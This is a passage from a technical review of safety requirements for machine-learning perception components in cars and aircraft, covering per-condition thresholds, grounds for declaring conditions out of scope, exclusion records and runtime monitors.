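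Risk can justify different thresholds in different classes. Pai starts from the aviation rule that a failure with minor consequences may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai then uses a fault tree, which traces how component failures combine, to set the share of this limit for missed signs at 4 in 10,000 per flight. The component's limit is half that, or 2 in 10,000 per sign, because Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight.

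For a car, let $s_k$ be the probability that a miss in class $k$ leads to a collision. If the developers accept a collision probability of at most $r$ per sign in every class, the threshold is

$$q_k \ge 1 - \frac{r}{s_k}.$$

If $r$ = 5% and every miss in clear air leads to a collision, the threshold in clear air is 95%. If the car drives so slowly in fog that only a quarter of misses lead to a collision, the threshold in fog is 80%, and the invented detector still fails.

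This calculation should leave out exposure, because including it would give rare classes easier thresholds. Suppose that each of the two conditions may contribute one miss per 100 signs overall. If two of those 100 signs are in fog, a recall of 50% in fog would be enough. If fog were half as common, the detector could miss every sign in it and still meet the requirement. Such thresholds may keep the total number of accidents low, but the rarity of fog doesn't reduce the danger to a passenger who is in it.

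A limit on the drop from a baseline fits the everyday meaning of robustness as stable performance. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes measuring a system under standard conditions and then setting a tolerable deviation, which is smaller where the risk is higher. However, a worse system can pass this test while a better one fails. With a limit of five percentage points, a detector that finds 70% of signs in clear air and 68% in fog passes, while one that finds 99% and 93% fails. A limit on the drop is therefore useful only when combined with a minimum for each class.

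### Human performance as the reference

Paterson and colleagues want their detector to be at least as capable in fog as "a highly competent human driver". Their fog test does not measure this, because it compares the detector with a fixed threshold rather than with people. To test this aim, they would have to show people the same foggy scenes and measure $h_k$.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, did collect human data, from about 2,000 participants who had to recognise cars in altered photographs. They used eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. To put all eight on one scale, they measured visual change with an existing image-quality score, VIF, which estimates how much of the information in the original image $x$ survives in the altered image $x'$:

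$$\Delta_v(x,x') = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x').$$

Hu and colleagues set the visual change $\Delta_v$ to 0 if an alteration is invisible or improves the image. They then used experiments to find the range of visual change that people tolerate for each alteration without performing worse. For frost, a model's accuracy must not fall below its accuracy on the original images as long as $\Delta_v$ is at most 0.84, and the model must keep giving the same labels, right or wrong, up to 0.91. They checked 13 image classifiers of the time against these requirements and report that the method exposed weaknesses that existing methods missed.

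The human data determine the range of conditions but not the required level of performance. The requirement limits the drop from the baseline to zero, so a model that recognises 70% of the cars both with and without frost passes, even if people recognise nearly all of them. The requirement also averages over all changes up to 0.84, so the result depends on the mix of light and heavy frost in the test.

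The main advantage is that the boundary does not depend on the model under test, as it would if a "high" lens scratch were defined as one that impairs detection. However, $\Delta_v$ compares an altered image with its original, and a car on a frosty road records only the frosty image. Engineers can therefore use the range to generate test images, but they need another measure of frost to assign operating data to a class.

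### MLR1 and MLR2

Paterson and colleagues turn the three safety requirements on the stop-sign detector into two requirements on its model. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for detecting a stop sign. MLR2 requires the model to satisfy MLR1 over the features and ranges in the stop-sign table.

A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. If developers accept boxes with lower scores, recall rises, but precision, the share of reported signs that are real, usually falls. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is the mean of this area over several labels.

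MLR1 is weaker than the requirement it is meant to support. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections, and never finds the other 10% at any confidence score, has an average precision of 0.90. It meets MLR1 but fails SR1, which requires detection in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, but this example suggests that 0.90 is too low for that. SR2 poses a different problem because it limits false detections per frame. Most frames on a real journey contain no stop sign, so precision on a data set full of stop signs does not reliably predict false detections on the road.

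The wording of MLR2 allows at least three readings. Under the loosest, the developer needs only a single score over a test set that contains all the listed conditions. The result then depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. Measured by recall, which is easier to average, the invented detector scores 95.9% if 2% of the signs are in fog. If the test set has equally many signs from each combination in the table, a quarter of them are in high fog, and the detector scores 82.8%.

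Elsewhere Paterson and colleagues describe evaluating the model "as each of the features" varies, which suggests a separate score for each of the 21 values in the table. Developers could vary one feature at a time and keep the others normal, which gives only 16 distinct conditions because the six normal values all describe the same clear scene. Alternatively, they could group all images with high fog, all dark images and so on, which gives 21 overlapping groups. Neither approach requires good performance on combinations of values. For example, suppose a detector finds no signs when high fog, darkness, 50% obscuration and severe damage coincide, and 97% of signs otherwise. If every combination has the same number of signs, its recall is at least 93% in all 21 groups.

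The strictest reading requires the model to reach 0.90 in each of up to 1,728 combinations. The matching data requirement supports this reading because it calls for samples of every viable combination, although it covers only whether the data are present, not how well the model performs on them. Under this reading, the developer must ensure that the model reaches 0.90 even when all six features take their worst values, unless that combination is excluded or has its own threshold.

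A requirement should cover combinations of features as well as single features. In one experiment in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a tree partly hid a stop sign in compound extreme conditions, and perception of the sign broke down severely. This one case does not show that the combination was worse than its worst single feature, but a requirement on single features alone would not have called for testing the combination.

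Average precision is also awkward to calculate for each combination, because frames without a sign have no value for damage or obscuration. A clearer version of MLR2 would set separate limits for missed signs and false detections. It could require a recall of at least 95% in every viable combination, and a false-detection rate below 1% per frame in each of the 192 combinations of weather and light.

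### A performance requirement with its conditions attached

In their work on camera degradation, Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that developers should not write performance and robustness as separate requirements, because the two are inherently coupled. A requirement needs both a threshold and the conditions in which it applies, since neither is a definite requirement alone. They therefore write each requirement as a performance requirement followed by a named set of conditions, called a partial operational domain (POD).

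In their example, a car is 50 metres from a pedestrian crossing. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under all the conditions in POD 1. POD 1 is the first row of their grid, in which the camera has no defects. Other rows would have their own requirements.

MLR2 already attaches conditions to a threshold, so the two approaches differ less than one would conclude from the argument. With the combined format, a developer can set different thresholds for a scratched lens and a clean one, and can trace a failed test to one requirement and one set of conditions, but the list of requirements is longer.

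Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, apply the format to a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. They begin with a conventional requirement that the lane detector must output the lane positions whenever the markings are visible. They object that this does not allow for a component that is sometimes wrong. Their template adds fields for the context, the measure, the acceptance threshold, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence.

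Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the thresholds from the hazard of leaving the lane. The probability that the car leaves its safe area must be below $10^{-8}$ per hour. The error in the car's estimated sideways position may therefore exceed 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames, apart from a small permitted probability of failure. They conclude that the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

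The reasoning behind these figures is weaker than their three decimal places suggest. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, the study assumes an initial error rate $P$ and an amplification factor of 1.05, and concludes that $P$ must be below 0.027. It does not print the full calculation, but the following condition reproduces the result:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} P \times 1.05^{\,i} < 6 \times 10^{-10}.$$

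Here the chance of an error rises by 5% with each frame, and the product is the chance of 143 errors in a row. With $P$ = 0.027, however, the factors exceed 1 from about the 76th frame, which is impossible for a probability. If the factors are capped at 1, the condition allows an initial error rate of about 24%.

The accuracy threshold of 0.889 matches neither figure, since it allows errors in 11.1% of cases. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify the relaxation from 2.7% by citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results, but give no numbers for either. They also mistakenly state the limit on mean squared position error as 0.66 metres. Squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres. The derivation of the threshold from the hazard is still useful because readers can criticise each of these steps, whereas MLR1's 0.90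 has no such derivation.

All these thresholds apply to a single POD, and the study tests no model. Shahbeigi and colleagues extend the thresholds by adding PODs one at a time, for example rain after sun, and pairing each requirement with a set of PODs. They do not specify whether a requirement paired with sun and rain must hold in each or only on average over both, so it is ambiguous in the same way as MLR2.

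### Two pedestrian detectors

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) requires a component to detect pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. The component may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, and the position it reports must be within 50 centimetres of the true one. The robustness requirement, RQ2, is that the component performs as required in every situation within the operational design domain, but it includes no rule for the classes of operating conditions.

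The 50 metres are based on a comfortable stop from 60 km/h, with the car slowing by 20 km/h each second. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds and travels about 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it didn't brake. The figure is therefore twice the stopping distance, and Gauerhof and colleagues do not explain why. The doubling may be a sensible margin, but a reader who wants to adjust the distance for fog needs to know the reason.

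One study tested a small neural network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. It measured the log-average miss rate, which summarises the share of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm rates. The network is now outdated, but the spread of its results is still instructive.

| Pedestrian's height in the image | Not occluded | 25–75% occluded | More than 75% occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
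| 50–75 pixels | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 pixels | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 pixels | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

Few of these groups have a miss rate close to the overall 29.03%. The worst results are for small figures, which are often distant pedestrians, and the requirement concerns detection at a distance. Most pedestrians in the videos were much closer than 50 metres.

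In snow, the miss rate for small, unoccluded pedestrians was lower, at 39.30%. This is little evidence that snow helps, because the snow was lying on the ground, not falling, and the videos came from only five locations, with most from one. Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that they could not assess RQ2 with these data. More data alone would not have been enough, because RQ2 also lacks a pass mark for any particular group.

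In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. They limited the operational design domain to clear daylight, a rural road and at most one pedestrian. The model may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Under the robustness requirements, the model must perform as required in all situations within the domain and identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance.

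Borg and colleagues reported results for the whole verification set and for eight overlapping slices, such as running pedestrians, children and occluded pedestrians. Here, a pedestrian counts as occluded when entering or leaving the camera's view, so that the box around them touches the edge of the image. The model missed a pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images within 50 metres, or 0.18%. In the occluded slice, it missed 165 of 1,031, or 16%.

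The two counts of 165 probably cover the same images, in which case every miss at close range involved a pedestrian at the edge of the view. On an earlier test set, the counts were 172 and 169. The model easily meets the 7% limit when the limit is applied to all close pedestrians together, but fails when it is applied to each slice. The model would have met the combined limit even if it had missed all 1,031 occluded pedestrians.

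Borg and colleagues record the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour and conclude that the model meets all its requirements. They identify children as the most troublesome slice, although recall was higher for children (94%) than for occluded pedestrians (84%). Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover.

The system tests offer some support for their conclusion. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, though two still ended in a collision because the pedestrian was too close. A person at the edge of one frame is often fully visible in the next, so a high miss rate in this slice may be tolerable. That would be a good reason to set a separate, looser threshold for occluded pedestrians, which the developers could have written down and justified before the test.

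Another of SMIRK's requirements changed between the specification and the test. The specification allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the table of results allows them in up to 3%. With its safety cage, an added check that rejects objects unlike the training data, the component had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but failed the requirement as written.

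## On what grounds can a class be declared out of scope?

Developers can declare a class out of scope only if they show that the component will not encounter those conditions in operation, or that the system stays acceptably safe if it does.

AMLAS requires developers to justify scope decisions in the safety case. In justification element J2.1 of its argument pattern for requirements, they explain how they turned the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model. According to Hawkins and colleagues, J2.1 should also justify the scope of the model's requirements and identify any system requirement that they do not fully cover. The system safety process, which deals with the whole vehicle, must then address whatever is missing. In their example, a detector must meet a real-time target, but its response time depends on the processor as well as the model, so tests of the model alone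 cannot show that it does. The system safety process must also address any excluded class, because excluding it from the model's requirements does not remove the risk.

| Ground | What the developers have to show | Sufficient alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The combination is physically impossible | No input from the class can ever reach the component | Yes |
| The class cannot contribute to a hazard | No error on these inputs can lead to harm | Yes |
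| Operating rules keep the system out | The rules work, even if conditions change during a journey | Yes |
| Another component handles it | That component has a requirement for the class and meets it | Yes |
| Exposure is negligible | The total risk from all such classes is acceptable | Only if those who accept the system's risk agree |
| The model cannot meet the requirement | The model fails there, which does not make the conditions any safer | No |
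| There is no data | Nobody knows how the model performs there | No |

### Impossible conditions

A combination of conditions is impossible if physics, geometry or the definitions of the values rule it out, as with sunlight glare at night. The evidence is a derivation that states its assumptions, so another engineer can check it without driving data. This is the most durable ground, because a larger fleet or a different route cannot make an impossible combination occur. When it fails, the cause is usually a loose definition, such as a definition of "glare" that also covers headlights.

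A gap in the recorded data does not show that a combination of conditions is impossible. Suppose fog affects one journey in 500, independently of other journeys. Developers who record 1,000 journeys have a 13.5% chance of recording no fog.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between exclusions derived from physics and exclusions based on low probability. If the relationship between two parameters follows from the laws of motion, developers can calculate which combinations to remove. If they have only estimated the relationship from data, they can remove improbable combinations, but this relaxes the requirement to cover the whole domain, and the certification authority has to accept it. Stefani and colleagues also warn against treating a correlation as a cause, because two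 conditions may have occurred separately so far only because of where the developers collected their data.

### Conditions in which errors do no harm

Stefani and colleagues apply their method to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They use calculations based on physics to exclude some situations. These situations can all occur, but the calculations are meant to show that they cannot lead to a collision. The exclusions therefore depend on the claim that the class cannot contribute to a hazard.

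Let $\tau$ be the number of seconds until the two aircraft are closest. A vertical separation of less than 100 feet at that moment counts as a near collision. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and the domain includes altitude differences of up to 1,500 feet. The largest altitude difference, in feet, from which a near collision is still possible is

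$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\bigl(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau\bigr).$$

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet if the other aircraft flies level, as it does in the scenarios that Stefani and colleagues used. Developers could then exclude an aircraft that is 1,000 feet higher. If the other aircraft can also descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit rises to 1,167 feet, and the aircraft 1,000 feet higher is a threat. Stefani and colleagues explain how to make this correction. Their list of parameters includes climbs and descents at that rate for the other aircraft, so the limit of 633 feet does not hold for the domain as listed.

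They also exclude all encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, on the grounds that these are not critical, but some are critical by their own threshold. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 50 feet below the other one and descending at 100 feet per minute, with 10 seconds left. The separation grows to only 67 feet, which is still a near collision. The system could also make such an encounter dangerous by wrongly advising the pilot to climb. A safer rule would exclude an encounter only if the separation stays above 100 feet whatever the system advises.

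Developers who use this ground need a hazard analysis that traces each possible error through the decision component to the vehicle's movement. The effect of an error can depend on its direction. Hawkins and colleagues point out, for example, that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph has less effect on safety than reading it as 70 mph. An exclusion may be justified for one requirement and not for another. If the detector misses a stop sign that faces a side road, nobody is harmed, so SR1 need not cover such signs. If it reports the same sign as being on the car's own route, the car may brake suddenly, so frames containing such signs have to stay in scope for SR2.

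### Operating rules

One ground for declaring a class out of scope is an operating rule that keeps the system away from those conditions. For example, a fleet operator may stop sending out cars when visibility is poor, and Borg and colleagues restricted their emergency-braking system to clear daylight. Besides the written rule, developers need evidence that something enforces it, such as a lock in the dispatch software, and records of how often cars have entered the conditions anyway.

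Paterson and colleagues require the images for the stop-sign detector to contain only signs found on UK roads. Because their images come from Germany, they have the irrelevant signs removed. This exclusion is reasonable for a car that stays in the UK, but a private car can be taken to France. A software lock that prevents automated driving outside the UK would support the exclusion better than a warning in the owner's manual.

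A rule is a weaker ground for exclusion when it depends on people who have never agreed to it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give the example of assuming that pedestrians always use the dedicated crossings, in templates for safety arguments that the consultancy Adelard produced for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A developer who relied on this assumption might exclude people who cross elsewhere, and those people would then be most at risk. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to record and review such assumptions.

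Checking visibility at the depot does not keep the car out of fog ten kilometres away, so the exclusion also has to cover conditions that develop during the journey. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to state their assumptions about the environment explicitly, either in its description or as additional safety requirements. An operating rule is better stated as a safety requirement, because someone then has to show that the rule works.

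### Another component handles it

Hawkins and colleagues allow a lighter burden on the machine-learning component if other components provide redundancy. For example, a car with an accurate map may be able to locate permanent stop signs even when dense fog hides them from its camera. Developers who rely on the map need to show that it has its own requirement for dense fog, that tests in dense fog indicate it meets that requirement, and that fog does not also disable the map's positioning system. They must also consider temporary signs, which may not be on the map. A laser scanner would be a less convincing backup because fog scatters its light too.

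If the backup is a person, the argument must also cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of a cancer-screening system, the developers must record how far an independent clinician scrutinises the output. A clinician who sees the machine's result first may not provide an independent check. Bloomfield and colleagues add that operational controls are difficult if no human is directly involved in running the system.

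The camera-degradation study by Shahbeigi and colleagues shows how a risk can end up with no one responsible for it. They exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these do not directly affect the visual content that the model processes. This is correct for a model that processes each frame separately, but a model that compares successive frames receives different input if some are missing.

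Dropped frames can be dangerous even for a model that processes one frame at a time, because the decision component may need several detections of each sign. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its camera records 30 frames per second. The car reaches a sign 80 metres away in four seconds, or 120 frames. If the camera drops nine tenths of them, only 12 remain. The detector can still satisfy SR1 by finding the sign in 95% of the frames it receives, but if the decision component needs 20 detections before it brakes, the car will not stop.

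A model cannot restore frames that the camera has dropped, so it makes sense to leave dropped frames out of the model's robustness requirement. But Shahbeigi and colleagues do not assign them to any other part of the car. Under J2.1, which is meant for this situation, the developers would identify dropped frames as outside the model's requirements, and the system safety process would set a minimum frame rate and specify what the car does below it.

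### Negligible exposure

Whether a class is rare enough to exclude depends on how much the system is used and how much harm its failures can do. Suppose a class contains one in a million of the stop signs that cars pass. A car that passes 10,000 stop signs a year would meet such a sign about once a century. A fleet of 1,000 cars would meet ten a year. If the detector missed all ten and a quarter of the misses led to a collision, this class would cause 2.5 collisions a year on average.

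Small exposures also add up. If developers exclude 1,000 of the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign table, each with an exposure of one in 100,000, they exclude 1% of all inputs. They should therefore set a limit on the combined risk of all the classes excluded on this ground. Otherwise, they could divide a common condition into many rare classes and exclude each one.

The exposures have to come from joint records of the conditions, because multiplying separate frequencies can be badly misleading. Suppose heavy rain affects 1% of signs, and branches or other objects hide half of the sign for 1% of signs. If the two conditions were independent, they would coincide at one sign in 10,000. But storms bring both rain and broken branches. If half of the obscured signs occur during heavy rain, the conditions coincide at one sign in 200.

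It is even harder to put a probability on deliberate attacks. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) present a method for building safety arguments and apply it to a driverless regional train. They consider the train's track detector, which marks the pixels in a camera image that show track. They require it to be robust to natural variations such as bad weather and dirt on the lens, but exclude adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an image or places a misleading pattern in the scene.

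Schnitzer and colleagues give two reasons for excluding attacks on the model: the system's risk analysis rated their likelihood as negligibly small, and even academics dispute the benefit of testing a model against attacks and hardening it. They require a written argument for the exclusion, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain. This is good practice because it makes the exclusion visible and subject to approval. They separately require a search for unknown weaknesses, so part of the analysis goes beyond the list of known conditions.

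The argument is incomplete because Schnitzer and colleagues give no figure for the likelihood of an attack and do not explain the reasoning behind the risk analysis's conclusion. Past records are poor evidence of future attacks, because an attacker can choose the time and place, and may choose this train because its detector is weak. The approving team also needs someone who understands security, which is not on the list of required expertise. The doubtful benefit of testing is a reason to look for other defences, such as restricting access to the track and the cameras, but it does not make an attack less likely or less harmful.

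Excluding attacks may also remove conditions that involve no attacker. Graffiti or an advertisement beside the track could mislead the detector in the same way as a pattern designed to do so. Developers who exclude attacks should therefore keep accidental patterns in scope as natural variation. Shahbeigi and colleagues, by contrast, include malicious attacks in their table of camera problems. A carmaker and a railway could reasonably decide differently, but each would need evidence about its own vehicles.

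Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude reflections that create ghost objects in the image, describing these reflections as corner cases outside the regular patterns of degradation. This is a weaker ground for exclusion than low exposure, because an irregular effect can still be common. A ghost image of a stop sign could cause the kind of false detection that SR2 limits. Before excluding reflections, developers would have to measure how often they occur or show that another component rejects the ghost objects.

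### When the model fails or the data are missing

A model's failure to meet a requirement in some class cannot by itself justify excluding that class. If a detector fails in dense fog, its developers have a good reason to keep the car out of dense fog, but no reason to believe that it will stay out. Allowing exclusions on this ground alone would also make the requirement pointless, because the developers of even a poor model could exclude every class in which it fails and report that it meets the requirement everywhere in scope.

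A supplier can reasonably state the conditions in which its detector failed, since all equipment has limits and stating them is more honest than claiming that the detector works everywhere. If it sells the same detector to several carmakers, it can do no more than publish these conditions, because it does not control where the cars drive. This information is useful, but before the conditions can be excluded, the carmaker still has to restrict the car's operation, provide another component for them, or show that failures there do not matter.

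A waiver is one of two formal ways Bloomfield and colleagues describe for dealing with a shortfall. The requirement stays in place, and the developers record that the system does not fully comply and why this is acceptable. Their example is waiving a privacy or security requirement on training data for the sake of safety. A waiver for missed stop signs is harder to justify. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that developers commonly explain why a non-compliance does not affect overall safety. For missed stop signs, this would require evidence that the misses are harmless or that another component prevents the harm, and that evidence, rather than the waiver itself, would be the ground for the exclusion.

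The other way is to narrow the safety claim and restrict the system's operation to match. Both changes are necessary. If the developers claim only that the car is safe in clear air, but the operator sends it out in fog, the passengers are in danger even though the claim may be true. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to explain the limitations clearly to those responsible for the risk and to pass them on to users, for example through training. They also suggest limited deployment to gain confidence. If no practicable control reduces the risk enough, they advise developers to consider not deploying the system at all.

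A lack of data is an even weaker ground, because nobody yet knows whether the model fails on the class. It is sensible to assume that it does until tests show otherwise. In the take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues, a lack of data is a legitimate reason to limit the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above, but the exclusion is complete only if another part of the component handles take-offs from below sea level or an operating rule prevents them.

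Developers can often replace missing data or collect it later. When Paterson and colleagues found too few images with heavy rain, they added synthetic ones and kept heavy rain in scope. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that models may behave differently on synthetic images, and they require similar average performance on real and synthetic data. If a class has no real images, developers can make this comparison only in neighbouring classes, such as moderate rain, and must assume that the result carries over. They can also have a person drive the car through the missing conditions while the detector runs without controlling anything. The operating restriction stays in force until there is enough data to reconsider it.

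### Merging rare categories

Developers can also exclude conditions without declaring anything out of scope, for example by merging a rare category with others. Paterson and colleagues require their data to contain an equal number of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. Their data contain too few caution signs for certain kinds of wildlife, so they combine these signs under a single label, which balances the data set.

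The data no longer meet the original requirement, which asked for equal numbers of each sign. The detector also no longer has to tell the wildlife signs apart. Suppose 90 of 100 test images with the merged label show deer signs. A detector that recognises every deer sign and no other wildlife sign would score 90%. This would in effect exclude the other signs, even though their label is still in scope.

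Merging signs into one class is harmless if the car should respond to all of them in the same way and the detector recognises each one. Developers can use the hazard analysis to check whether the responses should be the same, and can report results for each original sign to check whether the detector recognises it. If the car should slow down more for deer than for ducks, the merged label removes information that the decision component needs.

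Merging conditions has the same effect as merging labels. Stefani and colleagues suggest combining the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter. Test images for "heavy precipitation" might then show only rain, even though heavy snow can stick to a sign and cover it. They warn that grouping must not hide differences that matter for safety. To check for this, they recommend a sensitivity analysis or temporarily splitting the group to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears.

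In the VerticalCAS study, merging values removes far more combinations than the declared exclusions do. Stefani and colleagues merge nine possible values for the system's previous advice into one, and do the same with 32 intervals for the other aircraft's vertical speed. This reduces the number of combinations from 55,296,000 to 192,000, a factor of 288. The altitude limit and the exclusion of diverging encounters then remove about 60% of the remaining combinations.

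The paper discloses both mergers and explains that its analysis concerns the geometry of an encounter. The previous advice still matters for safety, because the system uses it to avoid switching back and forth between instructions. A test set could cover every remaining combination without checking whether the system tells a pilot to climb and, a second later, to descend. That behaviour would need a separate test.

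### Setting the boundary where the model fails

Developers can also exclude a condition above a certain level. In an illustrative plot from Paterson and colleagues, the detector fails the robustness requirement when the fog level exceeds 0.5. They propose that developers may argue that the requirement holds if fog in normal operation is expected to stay below 0.5.

This argument is sound only if the expected fog level comes from a source other than the model's test results, such as weather records. If the records showed that fog on the planned routes never exceeds 0.4, the detector would have a margin, but if they showed fog of 0.7, it would fail. If the developers instead set the top of the "high fog" interval at 0.5 because the model passes up to that point, the detector cannot fail. They have excluded all thicker fog because the model could not handle it, without recording an exclusion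 or restricting the car.

"Normal operation" also needs a definition. If it means the conditions on most days, it leaves out a few foggy mornings each winter when the car may still be driving. The developers have to convert the 0.5 into metres of visibility, because it is a value in a mathematical fog model and weather stations do not measure fog on that scale.

A simple safeguard is to fix the limits of each class before testing and record any later changes. Developers may still have good reasons to move a limit after a test. If the change narrows what the requirement covers, they should treat it as a new exclusion and justify it like any other.

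### An exclusion record for dense fog

A sound exclusion record has seven fields. The example below is for a fleet of 1,000 cars that use the stop-sign detector and each drive 500 hours a year. The figures for visibility, exposure and events are invented, except the 80 metres in SR1.

| Field | Entry for dense fog |
|---|---|
| Definition | Visibility below 80 metres, with any values on the other five dimensions. If "high fog" has this meaning, the exclusion covers 432 of the 1,728 combinations. |
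| Ground | An operating rule. Cars do not start an automated journey if visibility anywhere on the route is below 120 metres, and they end automated driving if it falls below 120 metres on the way. |
| Evidence | Three winters of visibility records from the routes; tests of the dispatch lock and the visibility sensor; trials in which cars meet fog during a journey. |
| Exposure | Without the rule, 0.2% of driving time, or 1,000 hours a year for the fleet. With the rule, about 300 unexpected entries a year of 20 seconds each, or 100 minutes in total. |
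| Who carries the remaining risk | The head of vehicle safety accepts the risk of unexpected entries. The fleet operator is responsible for the dispatch rule and tells passengers that the service stops in fog. |
| How the system detects entry | A visibility sensor that works independently of the stop-sign detector and triggers at 120 metres. |
| What triggers a review | Any entry that the sensor misses; more than 300 unexpected entries in a year; a new route, camera or maximum speed; otherwise, 12 months since the last review. |

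The ground for the exclusion is the operator's rule, which exists because the detector fails in dense fog. If the operator dropped the rule, the exclusion would no longer be valid, even if the detector had not changed. The gap between 80 and 120 metres gives the car time to react as the fog thickens. The detector must still meet its requirement in that range, because the car may still be driving while it ends the journey.

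The record gives the exposure with and without the rule because the two figures have different uses. The 1,000 hours without the rule show how much the operator gives up by following it, and how strong the pressure to ignore it may become. The head of vehicle safety has to decide whether to accept the 100 minutes that remain with the rule, and for that also needs an estimate of how many stop signs the cars would pass in that time and how many they would miss.

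Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing down the reasons for doubting a claim, which they call defeaters, and answering each one with evidence. One defeater here is that fog often collects in valleys, where the nearest weather station may not record it. The developers could answer it by comparing the station records with measurements from human-driven cars on the same routes. If the cars recorded much more fog than the stations did, the exposure figure would be too low, and the operator might need visibility sensors along the road.

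The developers should also check whether they need to exclude so much, since a slower car does not need to detect signs at 80 metres. If the car drove at 30 km/h in fog and lost 10 km/h each second when braking, it would need about 21 metres to stop, including a one-second delay before the brakes act. The developers could therefore keep visibility between 40 and 80 metres in scope, with a speed limit of 30 km/h and a requirement to detect signs at 30 metres. If the detector met this requirement in tests, they would need to exclude only fog with visibility below 40 metres.

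## What must the system do when an out-of-scope input arrives?

When an out-of-scope input arrives, the system must keep the risk acceptable without relying on the machine-learning component. If dense fog is out of scope, for example, a stop-sign detector is not required to find signs in it, but the detector still produces an output for every frame. Developers can keep the car out of the fog, have a monitor detect the fog and trigger a fallback, or show that the consequences of a wrong output are tolerable. Most systems need more than one of these, because restrictions sometimes fail and monitors sometimes miss out-of-scope inputs.

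### Keeping the system out

Prevention works best for conditions that stay in one place. A car can constantly compare its position with a map, so software can confine automated driving to certain roads or towns. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a car that drives itself only within the city of Vitoria. Its developers would also have to show that its GPS data and maps are current enough.

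Restrictions work less well against weather, which can change during a journey. Developers should therefore measure exposure with the restrictions in force, because the monitor must handle the exposure that remains.

### Three targets for a monitor

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors by what each is designed to detect. They built one monitor of each kind for a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing.

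| Target | Method for the runway model | Example of what it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the operational design domain | Compare the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges | Fog, because the data contain no weather record |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Compare each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images | An ordinary-looking image that the model gets wrong |
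| Wrong outputs | Compare values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections | A runway that the model misses entirely |

A monitor that measures the operating condition directly is the easiest to verify, because it applies a fixed rule to a reading with a physical meaning. Bloomfield and colleagues expect ordinary sensors to detect gross changes in the environment, as when a photocell registers that it is too dark to fly a drone. They recommend building the monitor without machine learning and giving it different input data from the component, so that one fault does not disable both. A separate visibility sensor follows this advice, but a monitor that shares the stop-sign detector's camera does not, because a dirty lens would affect both.

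Direct measurement only works for dimensions that have a sensor. The runway model's domain requires clear daylight, but the monitor could check only position and attitude, which stayed the same when Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their test images. The stop-sign car's instruments can measure rain, fog and ambient light. Damage to the sign and obscuration are much harder to measure, because the car would have to find the sign first.

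### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from the training data. It doesn't need a separate sensor for each condition, and developers often use it on the assumption that a model works on familiar inputs and fails on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this assumption is unreliable because a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and can fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

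One example is a network that labels small photographs. It is correct on 93.7% of the original test images and on 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose a monitor for unfamiliar images receives 1,000 of each kind and perfectly separates the brightened ones from the originals. It rejects all the brightened images, although the network labels 804 of them correctly. It accepts all the originals, including 63 that the network mislabels, and so misses 24% of the network's 259 errors.

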